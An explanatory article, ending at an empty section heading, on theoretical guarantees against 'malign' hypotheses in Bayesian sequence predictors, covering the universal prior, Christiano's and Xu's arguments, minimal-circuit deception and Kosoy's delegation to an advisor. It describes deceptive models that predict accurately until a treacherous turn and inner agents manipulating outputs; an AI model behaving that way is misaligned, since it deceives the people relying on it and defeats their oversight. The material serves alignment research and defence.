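# Formal guarantees against malign hypotheses in sequence predictors

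## Predicting sequences with weighted hypotheses, and how one of them could be malign

A sequence predictor assigns probabilities to the next item of a sequence, such as a bit, word, sensor reading or human action, based on the items so far. Language models are a familiar example, since they are trained largely to predict the next piece of a text. Theorists have studied an idealised predictor since the 1960s. It starts with a large collection of rules that might generate the sequence, gives each rule a weight for how likely it is to be correct, and adjusts the weights as data arrive. A short formula gives a finite bound on its total error over an unlimited future.

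That formula allows a candidate rule to contain an agent with goals of its own, a possibility that has worried AI safety researchers since about 2016. The agent could predict correctly while doing so gives it influence over the output, then predict falsely when someone relies on the answer. Formal guarantees against such "malign" rules are theorems that would exclude this failure, or at least put a small upper limit on its probability.

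### Hypotheses and their weights

A hypothesis, also called a model, is one candidate rule for generating the sequence. Given any history, it assigns a probability to each possible next item. Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight, and the prior weights sum to one. After each item, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave that item, then rescales the weights to sum to one again. These updated weights are the posterior weights. To predict the next item, the predictor averages the predictions of all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior weights. This average is the Bayesian mixture.

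Here are three hypotheses about a string of bits. "Coin" gives each bit an even chance of being 1. "Ones" predicts 1 forever. "Switch" predicts 1 for the first three bits and 0 after that. In this example, Ones is true, so the data are 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on.

| Bits so far | Coin | Ones | Switch | Mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
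| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 11 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 9/10 |
| 111 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/2 |
| 1111 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 0 | 17/18 |

Coin loses weight because it gave each observed bit a probability of only one half. Ones and Switch keep equal weights because data cannot separate hypotheses that agree on it. The mixture grows more confident for three bits, then drops to even odds on the fourth, where Switch departs from the truth. Observing the fourth bit eliminates Switch permanently, but only after the mixture has made the bad prediction.

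### Simplicity priors and the universal prior

A simplicity prior gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. In the usual form, a hypothesis ν whose description takes ℓ(ν) bits gets a weight proportional to

2^(−ℓ(ν)),

so that each extra bit of description halves the weight. The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed the approach in 1964, applies this to everything a computer could generate. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, write it as

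w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)) / Z,

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that generates sequences according to ν on some fixed universal computer, and Z is the constant that makes the weights sum to one.

No computer can run this predictor exactly, and no computable predictor can eventually learn every computable pattern, as this one does. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor and, at each step, choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

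The choice of universal computer also matters. Switching machines changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, so two versions of the prior can disagree enormously about any particular sequence. Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the mixture is reliable. It is reliable because every hypothesis in the class has some positive weight. But the danger from a malign hypothesis depends on how its weight compares with that of the true hypothesis, and a guarantee that both weights are positive doesn't determine how they compare.

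### The classical error bound

Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis, the one that generates the data. The squared error at each step is the sum, over every possible next item, of the squared difference between the true probability and the mixture's probability. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) states the classical result that the expected squared error, summed over infinitely many steps, is at most ln(1/w). Solomonoff found this result in 1978 for the universal prior.

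The proof uses the fact that the mixture's probability for any sequence is a sum over hypotheses, to which the true hypothesis contributes w times its own probability. The mixture's probability is therefore at least w times the true one. If loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to each item that came, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most log(1/w), on every sequence and at every length. The expected excess equals the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and the squared error at any step is at most the KL divergence at that step.

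For the universal prior, the bound becomes K ln 2, where K is the length of the shortest program for the true hypothesis. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total squared error stays below about 693, however many bits are predicted. In the three-hypothesis example, w is 1/4 and the bound is 1.39, while the actual total is about 0.71, of which the fourth bit contributes 0.5.

The logarithmic bound depends on averaging over all the hypotheses. A predictor that relies on the single most probable hypothesis can do exponentially worse, with error of the order of 1/w. Poland and Hutter prove this with a class of N hypotheses of equal weight. The true sequence is all 1s, and each rival hypothesis predicts 1s until a different step, then 0s from then on. Their predictor compares the best hypothesis that fits the history followed by a 0 with the best one that fits the history followed by a 1.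 At each of the first N − 1 steps, one rival switches to 0, so the two candidates have equal weight and the predictor gives even odds. Its total squared error is (N − 1)/2, or roughly 500,000 for a million hypotheses. For the same class, the mixture's bound is 13.8 and its actual squared error is about 1.3, because the mixture also counts all the hypotheses that still predict a 1.

This comparison also matters in practice. Poland and Hutter observe that fitting one neural network with a penalty on complexity, and then predicting with that network alone, is in effect a search for a single best hypothesis.

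All of these results assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is in the class the learner considers. This looks mild under the universal prior, where it requires only that some program generates the data, but it is a strong assumption for a learner that could run on real hardware. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*) make it their first assumption and list it among the main weaknesses of their results, since a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly.

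### A bound on the total, with no control over timing

The classical bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. As Poland and Hutter note, it implies that the expected number of steps on which the mixture is off by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε². For the 1,000-bit truth and ε = 1/2, this allows about 2,800 large errors anywhere in the sequence. The bound can also be a very loose limit on the total. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives an example in which it permits up to a million errors, while a sharper bound that accounts for the first observation permits only a constant number.

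Suppose now that only two hypotheses are left, the truth and a rival that makes identical predictions for a million steps and a wrong prediction at the next step. Each observation in the first million steps multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the rival started with 99 times the weight of the truth, it still does at step 1,000,001, and the mixture puts 99% of its probability on the wrong bit. The squared error at that step is 1.96, which is within the theorem's bound of ln(100), about 4.6. The average error per step is about two in a million.

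One can validly restart the bound at a later step, using the truth's posterior weight instead of its prior weight. This helps whenever the data have raised that weight, but here the truth still has a weight of 1/100 after a million correct predictions. A comment on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a post about predictors that hostile agents might exploit, argues that whoever designs a malicious hypothesis would presumably make it diverge from the correct one only late, so a long period of passive observation does not protect the predictor.

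Learners that only approximate the mixture can also fail persistently in a rare situation despite a good average score. Li and Teng consider a predictor whose KL divergence from the ideal mixture is at most η, or equivalently, whose average training loss is within η of the best possible. Averaged over environments according to the prior, its extra squared error is only of the order of η. In one particular environment of weight w, however, the extra error can reach the order of η/w, and they prove that this rate is tight. In their construction, they take a history to which the mixture assigns very low probability and replace the next predictions after it with coin flips. The rarer the history, the more predictions they can replace for the same small increase in average loss.

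### Malign hypotheses and inner misalignment

A malign hypothesis, unlike the merely wrong Switch in the example above, contains a goal-directed agent that predicts well until a false prediction serves its goal. Deliberately making a false prediction at a chosen moment is called a treacherous turn. The error bound is the same in both cases, but the consequences differ greatly. An ordinary wrong hypothesis errs at an arbitrary step, where the mistake will probably do little harm, whereas an agent can wait for the step where a mistake does the most harm.

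*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a sceptical post, traces the claim that a sensible prior could give such a hypothesis noticeable weight to a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* presents the core of the argument, which is that many short programs simulate whole universes whose inhabitants have preferences and reasons to influence predictions.

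A related worry comes from machine learning, where nobody writes down a list of hypotheses. Instead, a training procedure searches through possible settings of a neural network and keeps one that scores well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask what follows if the resulting network is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Training selects the network for its scores on the training data, so its internal objective may differ from the training objective in ways that do not affect those scores. In their toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may navigate competently to the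 red objects.

Inner misalignment is the general name for this failure, in which a learning process selects a model that pursues a goal other than the one it was selected for. The model need not be deceptive. The maze agent, for example, is not hiding its goal while it waits for an opportunity. A malign hypothesis is a deceptive model that belongs to a mixture and competes with the true hypothesis for weight.

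People disagree about whether that counts as inner misalignment. In the discussion beneath *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a 2021 essay, one participant argues that it doesn't, because even a perfect search for the best predictor under a bad prior would end in the same trouble. On this view the fault is in the specification, which makes it an outer alignment problem. The reply is that a problem can be both, and that someone has to fix the prior either way. According to the same reply, this problem differs from other complaints about priors because the concern is "rare but catastrophic errors", whereas usually it is enough for average error to be low or for mistakes to become infrequent.

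### When predictions become actions

A false prediction does no harm until someone acts on it. Cohen and colleagues call outputs "actions" if they change what the program later observes. A system that predicts what a human driver would do next, and then does it, is an agent in this sense, even though it was trained only to predict. Predictions can also affect events less directly. The post on making induction benign describes a hypothetical case in which people ask a predictor what a person in a sealed room will conclude after a year of thought, and use the answer before the year is up. A hypothesis that controlled the answer could make it a manipulative message.

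Acting on the outputs also weakens the classical bound, which holds on average over histories that the true hypothesis generates. A predictor that only watches always receives such histories, since a bad forecast at step 10 does not affect the bit at step 11. But if an imitating driver swerves at step 10, it faces a situation at step 11 that the human driver might never have met. Most earlier theory avoids this problem by letting the environment restart, which Cohen and colleagues compare to giving the driver a new car after every crash. Without restarts, it is not enough for errors to shrink to zero in the long run, because one early mistake can change all the situations that follow.

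A useful guarantee therefore has to bound the probability of a bad event. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* calls for such arguments, for example that catastrophe is very unlikely. Bounding average loss is a poor substitute, as is bounding any loss function with a fixed maximum. Cohen and colleagues point out that a rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% is much less alarming than a rise from one in a billion to 1%, because people may have had a very good reason for keeping the second event so rare. For a learner that imitates a person and sometimes asks that person for help, their theorem therefore limits the probability of any event that would be very unlikely if the person acted throughout.

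## 2016–2020: The argument that a simplicity prior favours malign hypotheses

How much a guarantee must achieve depends on how much prior weight malign hypotheses have. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that they probably make up the largest part of the universal prior, perhaps by far, whenever someone uses that prior for an important decision. His argument is informal and depends on the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

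An earlier version of the idea concerned AI systems that reason explicitly about where their data come from. Yudkowsky, in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016), credits Christiano with noticing that a distant superintelligence could simulate so many copies of an AI that the AI would conclude it was probably one of them. The superintelligence could then alter what the AI believed about its surroundings, including who was typing its instructions. Yudkowsky's main advice is to keep the AI from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. That advice doesn't help with the universal prior, which covers every program, including those that simulate distant superintelligences.

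### From short programs to false predictions

Christiano's post, "What does the universal prior actually look like?", describes people who connect a camera to a predictor that uses the universal prior, with no limit on computing time. They feed it the camera's bits so far, ask it for the next ones, and make economically significant decisions based on its answer.

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. Such a program needs only the laws and a starting state, and the universal prior does not penalise long running times. Christiano guesses that a Turing machine (the standard minimal model of a computer) with two to four internal states could produce a universe hospitable to life.
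2. Life appears in some of these universes, and after a very long time agents with goals control most of what is in them.
3. The program also needs an output channel, which is a rule for reading a sequence out of its universe. The rule might record the state of one location at regular intervals. Agents who control that location control what the hypothesis predicts.
4. Some of the agents discover that their physics is simple. They infer that their universe has noticeable weight in the universal prior, so that anyone who consults the prior gives them some influence.
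5. These agents search other universes for occasions on which someone uses the prior to make an important decision. They pick one at random, work out what data the predictor there will receive, and write those data to the output channels they think most likely.
6. If they have picked our camera, they write its true bits until the moment they have chosen for a treacherous turn.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes the passage behind the fifth step. In that passage, the agents look mainly for people whose version of the prior puts a lot of weight on the agents' own universe, because that is where they have the most leverage.

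Five years later Christiano called the original post "pretty unclear" and retold it as a story in the comments on *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*. In this version the agents are our own descendants. They learn that their physics is a Turing machine with 22 states, suspect that they exist inside somebody's universal prior, and devote a tiny fraction of their resources to getting a message out. Some run high-energy experiments that might trigger an output rule, and others arrange matter in star-sized clumps or build enormous numbers of cameras, but they never learn whether any of it works.

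If the agents do something with probability 2^(−k), the hypothesis that contains them gives the resulting data 2^(−k) times the probability it would otherwise have, which has the same effect as adding k bits to the program. A probability of only 1% that a civilisation attempts the plan is therefore equivalent to about 7 extra bits, which is why Christiano is untroubled by the objection that most civilisations would have better things to do.

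### Bridge rules and the count of bits

The competitor is the honest physical hypothesis, which describes our universe and reads the camera's data from it. To predict that data, it needs bridge rules as well as the laws of physics. These rules specify which camera to read, where and when to find it, and how the states of its parts correspond to bits. They could be much longer than the laws, since they have to pick out one camera on one planet from the universe.

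Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, wrote in a review beneath *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that malign hypotheses get more weight because their bridge rules take fewer bits to specify. This might be so for two reasons. First, the agents can bring the data to a convenient place, so their program might read from the simplest location in its universe, while the honest program has to read from wherever the camera is. Second, the agents choose only among data streams that matter to them. If one planet in a million has life, agents who consider only inhabited planets need about 20 fewer bits to pick out Earth than a rule that locates it by position among all planets.

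The bit counts in the following table are invented. They serve only to show how the comparison works.

| What has to be specified | Honest physical hypothesis | Hypothesis with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the agents' universe | – | 40 |
| Output channel in the agents' universe | – | 10 |
| The agents attempt the plan and use that channel | – | 20 |
| Our universe | 400 | 400 |
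| The camera's data stream within our universe | 600 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 970 |

The last two entries in the right-hand column measure how improbable it is that the agents choose our universe, and then our camera from among the data streams worth corrupting. They are not part of the program. The agents' hypothesis needs 70 bits that the true hypothesis doesn't, but it needs 100 fewer bits to find the camera. The difference of 30 bits gives it about a billion times the weight of the true hypothesis. That ratio stays the same while both predict correctly, so when the agents finally write a false bit, the mixture follows them almost completely.

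If the saving on the camera is 60 bits instead of 100, the agents' hypothesis needs 1,010 bits and has about a thousandth of the weight of the true hypothesis. The conclusion depends on whether the saving exceeds the overhead, and small changes in either greatly change the hypotheses' relative weights. In a 2018 discussion, Christiano agreed that the conclusion depends entirely on these constants.

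The second kind of saving is called the "anthropic update". *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* treats it as the core of Christiano's argument: the agents can take into account that somebody is feeding the data to a predictor with a specific prior, and the predictor cannot. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal computer, which also helps the agents. They can ignore anyone whose version of the prior makes their universe complicated, since the agents would have little influence there anyway.

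A program might make the same update without any agents. It would list the occasions on which someone uses this prior for an important decision, and then predict what physics implies for each. Such a program would gain the same advantage in length and would never make a treacherous turn. Christiano expects it to be too long to compete, because describing the prior in its own minimal programming language would take far more bits than describing a simple universe. A program that simulates agents doesn't need to include that description, because the agents work out the prior for themselves. Michael Cohen, the first author of the imitation-learning paper, doubts this in the discussion beneath *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*. Christiano's argument requires that specifying the update through a civilisation take fewer bits than writing it directly into the program.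 Cohen sees little reason to believe this after counting the bits needed to make the agents behave as required.

None of the six steps is a theorem. The definition of the universal prior does guarantee that every such program has positive weight, and a difference in length converts exactly into a ratio of weights. But nobody has produced a short program that provably contains agents of this kind, shown that they would want to influence the prior, or bounded the probability that they would succeed. In a later post, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth, a former sceptic, reports being partly persuaded, but a comment beneath it notes that the argument may not survive an attempt to write it out precisely.

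### Programs with different aims

*Malign Prior Arguments* (abramdemski, 2026) lists Vlad Mikulik's 2018 clarification among the variations on Christiano's argument. Mikulik separates a general claim from the story about alien civilisations. The general claim's premise is that, for some sequences, a program containing a reasoner that decides to output the sequence takes fewer bits to specify than the process we would expect to generate it. If so, the reasoner's program supplies most of the prior probability of those sequences.

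A false continuation of the camera's data could begin in the same way as the true one. To produce the false continuation without an agent, a program would have to describe our world and then add an arbitrary exception, which could take many bits. A program that contains a reasoner might need fewer, provided that the reasoner can be specified in few bits, has unlimited time to think and has goals that the false continuation would serve. Christiano's civilisations are one way to construct such a reasoner. Mikulik finds it very plausible that this effect occurs for some sequences, but doubts that it occurs for most, and does not accept that agents quite dominate the prior as a whole.

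The agents also would not all want the same thing. Some would favour one false continuation, some another, and some the true one. Mikulik leaves open which of them would prevail. The predictor would still be untrustworthy, because even its correct predictions would depend on what enough of the agents wanted. If a hundred malign programs shared nearly all the weight equally, and forty of them favoured the true continuation, the mixture would give that continuation a probability of about 40%, however strongly ordinary physics implied it.

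One participant in the discussion that followed thought that a deceptive program would always be longer than an honest one, because an agent that targets a particular sequence needs all the information required to specify that sequence, plus the machinery of agency. Christiano answered that the program does not have to specify the target, because the agents choose at random from the sequences they would like to influence. If one sequence in a quadrillion is worth influencing, this takes about 50 fewer bits than a rule that has to pick from all sequences. The critic replied that a sequence worth predicting must have some simple feature that makes it so, and that an honest program could use the same feature. Christiano disagreed, because a camera that a robot relies on is more important than any other spot on Earth but no simpler to describe, and importance is hard to define in a few bits.

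Mikulik's own main doubt is whether agents would have reason to spend much effort corrupting the universal prior, since hardly anyone would act on its exact form, which no computer can run. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* later developed this doubt into a fuller critique.

### Xu's restatement and estimates

Mark Xu's version of the argument, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), starts with an invented programming language. It works like Python, except that every letter and digit outside quotation marks must be written ten times in a row. Python has a command that runs quoted text as a program, so for almost any task the shortest solution in the new language is to write that one command with the repeated characters and put ordinary Python inside the quotation marks. If the new language had a security feature that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs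 would bypass it.

Xu suggests that simulating another universe could be a similarly indirect way to predict a sequence. To predict what a person will type next, a program could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. Larger simulations have simpler starting conditions but need a more complicated rule for finding the person. The program could instead simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and read the answer from them. If their universe is simple enough, this could be the shortest of the four programs.

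Xu also estimates how many bytes it takes to specify a universe with agents, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have produced versions of 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language, and the 6-byte version contains only about 4 bytes of information. Xu allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 bytes for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals. The total comes to perhaps 16 bytes, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes to be safe. The starting pattern is the least certain item. Small patterns that grow forever are known, but Xu acknowledges making a non-expert's guess that an 8-by-8 pattern could lead to intelligent life.

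Xu compares this with about a million bytes, a rough figure for the information in the predictor's data by the time someone uses the predictor for an important decision. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the honest hypothesis has to account for the same million bytes, and only the difference between the two hypotheses affects their relative weight. Xu suggests that perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits the agents, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Together these save the agents 30 to 40 bits, but the low end of Xu's range for the agents' universe is 10 bytes, or 80 bits. On these numbers the agents lose unless they save at least another 40 bits by not having to locate one planet and one sensor among all the others. They may well save that much, but Xu gives no estimate.

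### Objections that Xu considers

One objection is that a malign hypothesis must be longer than an honest one, since it has to predict correctly and then also switch. This is true of a rule like Switch in the three-hypothesis example, whose description must include the step at which it changes. Xu replies that the agents' program contains no such instruction. It contains the laws of a universe, and the agents work out the plan to be accurate first and deceptive later. Xu is right that the treacherous turn adds nothing to the length of a program that already contains capable agents with the right motive, but the agents themselves may still make the program longer than the honest hypothesis.

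Two other objections concern the output channel. The first is that the simplest channel in the Game of Life would read a cell from the first moment, long before anyone is alive to control it, and the resulting wrong predictions would eliminate the hypothesis. But an honest program that predicts a person's typing also needs a late starting time, and even a very large number can have a very short description. The second objection is that a channel might be too fast, with a new bit due at every tick of the simulated clock, while the agents need far longer to work out each prediction. However, they could finish the whole calculation first and broadcast the results afterwards. If their physics prevents them from controlling the channel that quickly, Xu expects them to use the simplest channel they can manage.

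The agents also need computing power to simulate other universes in enough detail to know who is using the prior and what data the predictor will receive, and they could use that power for things they value directly. Xu's answer is that a single large use of computing power could bring influence over many universes, and that some civilisations will have vastly more of it than others. This answer is weaker than the replies about channels. Xu calls the amount of computing required an empirical question, and concedes that it grows if accurate predictions depend on precise historical detail.

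Xu's last objection resembles the point about conflicting aims. If civilisations push every decision in all directions, their efforts might cancel, and agents who foresee this would not bother. Xu doubts that they would cancel, because weight falls so steeply with description length. A universe that takes 10 bits fewer to describe than its nearest rival has about a thousand times the weight, so a single civilisation could dominate a given decision. A hundred equally simple civilisations could each act with a probability of 1%. They could also agree on a compromise through acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate cooperate by predicting one another's reasoning, though this is far more speculative than the other possibilities.

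Xu also mentions some defences. A speed prior, which penalises long running times, might disadvantage programs that have to simulate a universe before they predict anything, although very fast civilisations could still succeed. People could let precise historical data determine which universal computer defines the prior, so that the agents would need a computationally demanding simulation to learn which version to target. If everyone distrusts the universal prior and refuses to use it, nobody has a reason to attack it, but that protection disappears if even some civilisations keep using it for important decisions.

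### Whether the agents could find the channel

Cohen's sharpest objection, in the discussion beneath *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, is that the agents have no evidence about where the output channel is. In a Turing machine that writes its predictions to a separate output tape, nothing on that tape affects the simulated universe. Cohen takes a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could write 0, write 1 or do nothing. Even agents who understand everything else about their physics face 3^80 possibilities, and they cannot reason their way to the right one, which takes about 127 bits to identify. Cohen argues that sensible agents would not risk anything on such a guess, and that a hypothesis which makes them do so has to override their good judgement a few bits at a time.

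Christiano answered that the honest hypothesis has the same difficulty. None of those 3^80 rules reads the data from a camera. A program that did would need much more machinery, for instance to track the magnetisation of a moving piece of a hard drive. The comparison should therefore include all the longer programs that extract something orderly from a universe. Christiano thinks far more of them would read a signal that a determined civilisation had made conspicuous than would read one particular camera whose builders gave no thought to making it conspicuous. The agents can also use many channels at once and ignore those they can't control.

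This reply weakens the impossibility argument because the agents only have to do better than the camera, not well in absolute terms. But Christiano's belief that they would win by a huge margin is a judgement about the distribution of programs, and neither side has calculated it.

### Better priors and other learners

If the anthropic update gives the agents their advantage, an obvious remedy is to build the same update into the predictor. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how this could fail. Aliens could build real predictors on real planets, made to resemble the places where life arises naturally, and give each predictor data that begin like ours and end with a message of the aliens' choosing. If they built enough of these "zoos", most of the predictors in the universe that had seen our data would go on to see the aliens' message, and a predictor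 that reasoned correctly about its own situation would expect the message too. Later proposals focus on the bridge rules and try to make the non-malign ones simpler to specify.

In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy argues that the problem extends beyond the universal prior. Any learner is vulnerable to malign hypotheses if it prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own inputs, and can reason well enough to estimate what kinds of civilisation exist. A speed prior or a neural network could meet all three conditions. Kosoy acknowledges supporting this argument with a story rather than a formal analysis.

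Another commenter on the review suggested that an AI could stop and consult its human supervisor whenever its motives conflicted. Kosoy objected that an AI that stops at every slight disagreement would never do anything, while one that tolerates some disagreement would follow the malign hypotheses, because it considers them astronomically more likely than the true one.

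## 2017–2020: Smallest circuits, delegation and pessimism as early safeguards

The universal prior ignores running time, so one safeguard against malign hypotheses is to favour hypotheses that compute less. Another is to accept that some hypotheses may be malign and limit when the learner acts on them. Researchers tried both between 2017 and 2020. They found a counterexample to the approach of favouring small computations. They proved theorems about limiting when the learner acts, but only for small or idealised learners.

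### The smallest circuit

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates with no loops. Each gate works once per input, so the number of gates measures how much computation the circuit does. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting a person's behaviour to a given accuracy, could be a "daemon". This was the usual word at the time for the kind of agent that a malign hypothesis contains.

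Christiano suspected it could not. Suppose an agent reasons at length about whether to predict well, and concludes that for now it should. A smaller circuit could have the answer "yes" built in and leave out the reasoning. It would predict just as well and could never reach a different answer later.

The natural way to prove this would be to show how to turn any circuit containing such an agent into a smaller one without it. But if the circuit is cryptographically scrambled, no efficient procedure can separate the useful calculation from the agent's scheming. A smaller honest circuit might still exist, but the proof would have to show that it does without an efficient method for finding it. A theorem would also have to exclude some problems, such as predicting an opponent's moves in a game, where even the smallest circuit may have to contain a model of the opponent and its hostile intentions.

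Wei Dai, a commenter, raised a further difficulty using human evolution as an example. Natural selection favours people who leave descendants, but a brain with limited computing power does better at this by pursuing tasty food and allies than by working out what to do from first principles. The smallest circuit for the same task would plausibly pursue food and allies too, even in surroundings where this no longer helped. Christiano agreed, and restricted the conjecture to agents capable of a treacherous turn, namely those that reason backwards from a further goal, such as survival, to the conclusion that they should perform well. A circuit that pursues food is more like the maze agent that headed for red objects, which was misaligned but not deceptive.

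### Hubinger's counterexample

Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argued in 2019 that even the restricted conjecture fails. The argument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* rests on two assumptions:

- For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that earns a required average reward works by searching for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then running it. The tasks might have the form "classify this image, given this training data", so that the circuit has to do some learning of its own.
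- On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.

Hubinger then combines the n tasks into one. The combined task starts by choosing one of the original tasks at random, with equal probability, and continues exactly as that task would. A policy π therefore earns

V(π) = (V₁(π) + … + Vₙ(π)) / n,

where Vᵢ(π) is its expected reward on task i. This is also its average reward over the original set, so a circuit meets the requirement on the combined task exactly when it meets the requirement on the set. The smallest such circuit is the same in both cases, and it behaves deceptively whenever the bad task comes up. There is then a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

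The result depends mostly on the proof's assumptions. One commenter observed that the proof uses no property of deception or search. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive on one of them, then the smallest circuit for a single task can be deceptive too, and the converse is trivial. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, and replied that he included the account of search to make the assumptions plausible.

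Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would search at all. If a good policy exists, a circuit could have it built in and skip the search, just as it could skip the reasoning about whether to cooperate. Hubinger answered that this works only for a limited number of tasks. Storing separate answers takes more gates as tasks are added, whereas one learning algorithm can serve them all. For example, it is hard to see what would beat a procedure like gradient descent, which moves downhill step by step, for finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function. The commenter accepted that a table of stored answers would lose if the set of tasks were infinite, but still expected the smallest circuit to rely on good shortcuts instead of a general search. The disagreement remained unsettled because neither could produce the smallest circuit for such a task.

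If Hubinger's assumptions hold, a preference for small circuits fails because it controls only the outer circuit. That circuit may find a policy most quickly by looking for a simple one, and the problem with simplicity priors then returns one level down. Christiano later called the argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer". As a repair, he suggested that people judging the circuit's forecasts could give more credit to those from an inner search that also penalises computation, provided they understood why the penalty makes a search safer. He thought it "totally unclear" whether this could work at every level.

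Small circuits might be impractical even if they were safe. Christiano acknowledged from the start that almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simplicity, and treated the question mainly as a way to develop useful concepts. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's later views, accepts that deceptive models need more computation than honest ones. But it rejects favouring models that use less computation as a strategy, because they would probably perform too poorly to compete.

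### Facts that only the hostile agent can use

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, had already asked why a capable agent would need help from a hostile one. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune can either design one itself or simulate an alien civilisation and ask it for a design. The aliens might supply a rocket that reaches Neptune but also carries robots that serve the aliens' goals. Taylor found it strange that the agent would get a better rocket by thinking about aliens who think about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly.

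Taylor's toy model uses a hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards from the result. Every rocket design is a string of bits. A design succeeds if its hash starts with 100 zeros, which happens for about one string in 10^30. It is treacherous if its first bit is 1. The alien knows two successful designs, one treacherous and one harmless. The designer knows neither, so the alien sends only the treacherous one. The designer confirms that its hash starts with 100 zeros and builds it, because a treacherous success is better than a failure.

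The designer's computer derived both designs while simulating the alien. If the designer could use those facts directly, it would ignore the alien's message and build the harmless rocket. Taylor therefore argued that hostile agents should not be a problem for an ideal agent, meaning one that learns every logical fact its own computations establish. A Bayesian mixture falls short of this ideal because it weighs each hypothesis only by its predictions and uses nothing else that the hypothesis's program computes.

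In a follow-up, *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, Taylor doubted that the argument always holds. The most efficient agents would probably contain hostile subagents and use some of their resources to defend against them, much as a whale's body defends against cancer. Better protection could require much more computation if subagents have their own subagents and every level needs protection. For example, if each of ten levels takes 10% longer and the delays multiply, the whole computation takes about 2.6 times as long.

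### Delegation to an advisor

Vanessa Kosoy's approach lets the learner keep hypotheses that may be malign but stops it from acting on them alone. Her original aim was to protect a learner from traps, which are states that permanently ruin its prospects. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two environments. In the first, action a earns a reward of 1 and changes nothing, while action b leads to a state in which every later reward is 0. In the second, the two actions swap roles. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out by experiment.

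Kosoy's learner can delegate, meaning it lets an advisor choose the action and observes the choice. It starts with N equally weighted hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it.

1. At regular intervals, the learner draws one hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights, and plans to follow the policy that is best under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks every remaining hypothesis. If any of them gives the advisor zero probability of taking that action in the current state, the learner delegates.
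3. It updates the weights on what happens, including the advisor's choice if it delegated.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.

The check in step 2 protects the learner under two assumptions about the advisor. The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it takes a best long-term action with a probability above some ε. Kosoy calls such an advisor ε-sane. An ε-sane advisor need not be competent, so the learner can become much better than its advisor. For example, in an environment without traps, an advisor that acts at random is ε-sane for a small enough ε.

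Suppose 99 of 100 hypotheses are malign and favor a fatal action. They also assign some chance to the advisor taking it, while the true hypothesis assigns none. A Bayesian mixture would favor the fatal action, but Kosoy's learner delegates to the advisor as long as the true hypothesis has a weight of at least η. Malign hypotheses can therefore make the learner delegate, but they cannot make it take an action that the true hypothesis rules out.

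The learner doesn't need to delegate often, because each delegation is informative. It delegates when hypotheses that still have noticeable weight disagree about what the advisor might do, so the advisor's choice is evidence about which of them is right. The expected information from one delegation is at least on the order of ηε. Identifying the true hypothesis takes only ln N of information in total, so the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of ln N/(ηε). The learner also discards hypotheses and might discard the true one, but Kosoy bounds the probability of this by η(N − 1).

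### The regret guarantee and its limits

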